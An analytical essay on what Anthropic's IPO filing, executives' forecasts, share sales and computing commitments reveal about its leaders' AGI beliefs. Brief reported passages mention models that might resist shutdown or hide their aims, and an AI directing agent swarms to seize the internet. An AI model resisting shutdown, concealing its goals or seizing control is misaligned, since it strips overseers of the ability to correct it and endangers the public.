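In September he warned that, six to twelve months from then, an AI system could be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In an essay of 12 September, quoted in Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he argued that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He puts the chance of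 AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. His co-founder Jack Clark has given a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*.

Anthropic's S-1 warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and of models that might resist shutdown or hide their aims. None of the detailed accounts of these warnings quotes a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe. An amendment of 2 November came closer to giving a date for AGI.

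| Statement | Time given | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei on agents taking over the internet | Within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 | None ("could") |
| Amodei on AI destroying humanity | None | 10–25% |
| Clark on AI creating its own successor | End of 2028 | 60% |
| S-1 of 26 October on catastrophic risk | None | None ("could") |
| S-1 amendment of 2 November on dramatically faster AI progress | "Imminently" | None ("could") |

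In the amendment, Anthropic stated that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it could imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage at length. METR published its findings three days later. Anthropic had the right to redact those findings, so it presumably knew roughly what they would say, and an investor who bought shares without being told might have had grounds to sue. If that is why Anthropic included the statement, legal liability made it disclose a shorter timeline. The statement was still more cautious than the view of Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi, who thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

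The amendment also helps to score Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If we use the six-month end of his range and count only Anthropic's code, his slippage ratio is at most about 3.

A filing's list of risks is a poor guide to what the company expects. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, which went public in June, filled 38 of more than 250. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company is better protected if it has warned of a danger that later occurs, and it loses little by warning of one that doesn't. So the lawyers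 include anything that could happen, and a reader can't tell whether the company thinks a given risk has a 30 per cent chance or a one in a thousand chance.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk as a danger because they "may be used against us in litigation". This legal risk gives Amodei a new reason to be vague in interviews now that the company is public.

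The filing also has the opposite bias, toward understating risk. In an earlier close reading, thezvi argues that Anthropic plays the danger down quite a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice to sound like a normal company. The company has to tell investors about every risk but still wants them to buy, so neither the filing's length nor its calm tone reliably shows what Amodei thinks.

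### Options and share sales

Executives can say things they don't believe, even under oath, so economists have looked at what they do with their own money. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) used stock options, which let an executive buy her company's shares at a fixed price for a number of years. Because most of a chief executive's wealth and future pay already depend on the company, a cautious executive would use the options after the share price had risen a lot, sell the shares and put the money elsewhere. An executive who keeps waiting is betting that the price will rise further.

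Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. One test classed chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options with five years left to run when the share price was at least 67 per cent above the exercise price. Another did so if they held an option into its final year although it was already at least 40 per cent in profit. On average, these executives gained nothing by waiting, compared with selling earlier and buying an index of large American companies, which suggests they weren't acting on good private information. Their companies' investment also rose and fell more closely with the cash available, especially where raising money meant issuing new shares. That makes sense if the executives thought their shares were too cheap to sell.

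Checking whether leaders sell their shares can help separate sincere optimism from promotion, which counting missed dates can't do. A promoter who doesn't believe her own forecast should sell while others still believe it, whereas an optimist should hold.

Musk counts as an optimist by this test. In 2012 Tesla granted him options to buy shares at $6.24 each, adjusted for a later stock split. They expired in August 2022, and he waited until the last months of 2021 to use them, when the shares cost about $1,000. But he may have waited for other reasons. He could borrow against his Tesla shares without selling them, waiting put off a very large tax bill, and he has long wanted to keep control of the company. He could also have been hopeful about electric cars while doubting the dates he gave for self-driving.

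Great wealth also weakens the test. Suppose an executive's options are worth $10 million today and will be worth either $25 million or nothing in two years, and that each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. If she has $2 million in other wealth, she should wait only if she thinks the good outcome is at least 69 per cent likely. If she has $1 billion in other wealth, 40 per cent is enough, so waiting reveals much less about what she believes.

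Buying shares can be a form of promotion. In September 2025 Musk bought about $1 billion of Tesla stock. The price rose by more than 3 per cent on the day the purchase became public, which added several times $1 billion to the value of the shares he already owned. He may have thought the stock was undervalued, but he would have made a paper gain that day even if he hadn't thought so.

Anthropic's IPO so far reveals little about what its insiders privately believe. The company sold 980 million shares at $83, and about 956 million of them were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Existing shareholders therefore sold only about 24 million, worth $2 billion. This is weak evidence of confidence, because most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders can't for up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's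 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, but those who did may have had personal reasons, such as buying a house.

The co-founders' restriction on selling could last until November 2027. Their sales after that will be more informative, particularly if they differ from plans the co-founders announced in advance. The delay also gives them some reason to avoid forecasts that would visibly fail before then, but it doesn't discourage a forecast for 2028.

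### Spending on computing

People often take AI companies' enormous spending as proof that their leaders believe in AGI. By the time of its November filing, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic can end some of these commitments early. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* notes that Anthropic can leave from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe about $9 billion for the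 notice period. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are firmer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic must pay the three companies a total of $252 billion "regardless of actual usage".

Someone who thought AGI was decades away and Claude was a very good programming tool could have signed even Anthropic's firm commitments. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, which is close to a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. The remaining $826 billion, if spread evenly over nine years, would come to about $92 billion a year. Computing cost Anthropic 48 per cent of its sales in the second quarter of 2026. At that share, it would need revenue of about $190 billion a year, or 2.8 times the third-quarter rate, which it would reach in about three years if it grew 40 per cent a year. This is a rough guide, because the real payments won't be even.

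A possible jackpot widens the range of beliefs further. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a new AI company for 80 per cent of its shares, and the founder keeps 20 per cent without putting in any money. The company spends everything on a data centre. If AGI arrives by 2030 the company is worth $100 billion, and if it doesn't, the equipment sells for $4 billion. With a probability *p* of AGI by 2030, the investors break even when

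0.8 × [100*p* + 4(1 − *p*)] = 10, which gives *p* ≈ 9 per cent

So the investors can fund the company while thinking there is a 90 per cent chance that it will miss the date. The founder doesn't need to believe in the date at all, because she paid nothing for her shares, which are worth $20 billion if AGI arrives and $800 million if it doesn't. A public forecast of AGI by 2030 would help her raise the money, and the spending that followed would look like proof that she believed the forecast.

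AI companies' chip suppliers often invest in them too, which makes it harder to infer what the suppliers expect from AGI from their investments. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its IPO, and several of them sell Anthropic computing or make the chips it uses. Such a supplier may be investing partly to support demand for its own products, which would make sense whatever it expected from AGI.

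Spending can also understate a leader's confidence that AGI is near. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that buying enough computing for the fastest growth he could foresee might bankrupt Anthropic if that growth came even a year late. A leader who thinks AGI is 60 per cent likely by 2028 must keep the company solvent if it doesn't arrive by then, so she may buy no more computing than a rival who thinks it is 20 per cent likely. The length of a contract doesn't settle when a company expects AGI either. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036, but a company would have a use for that computing whether it expected to be running AGI from 2028 or serving ordinary customers until 2040.
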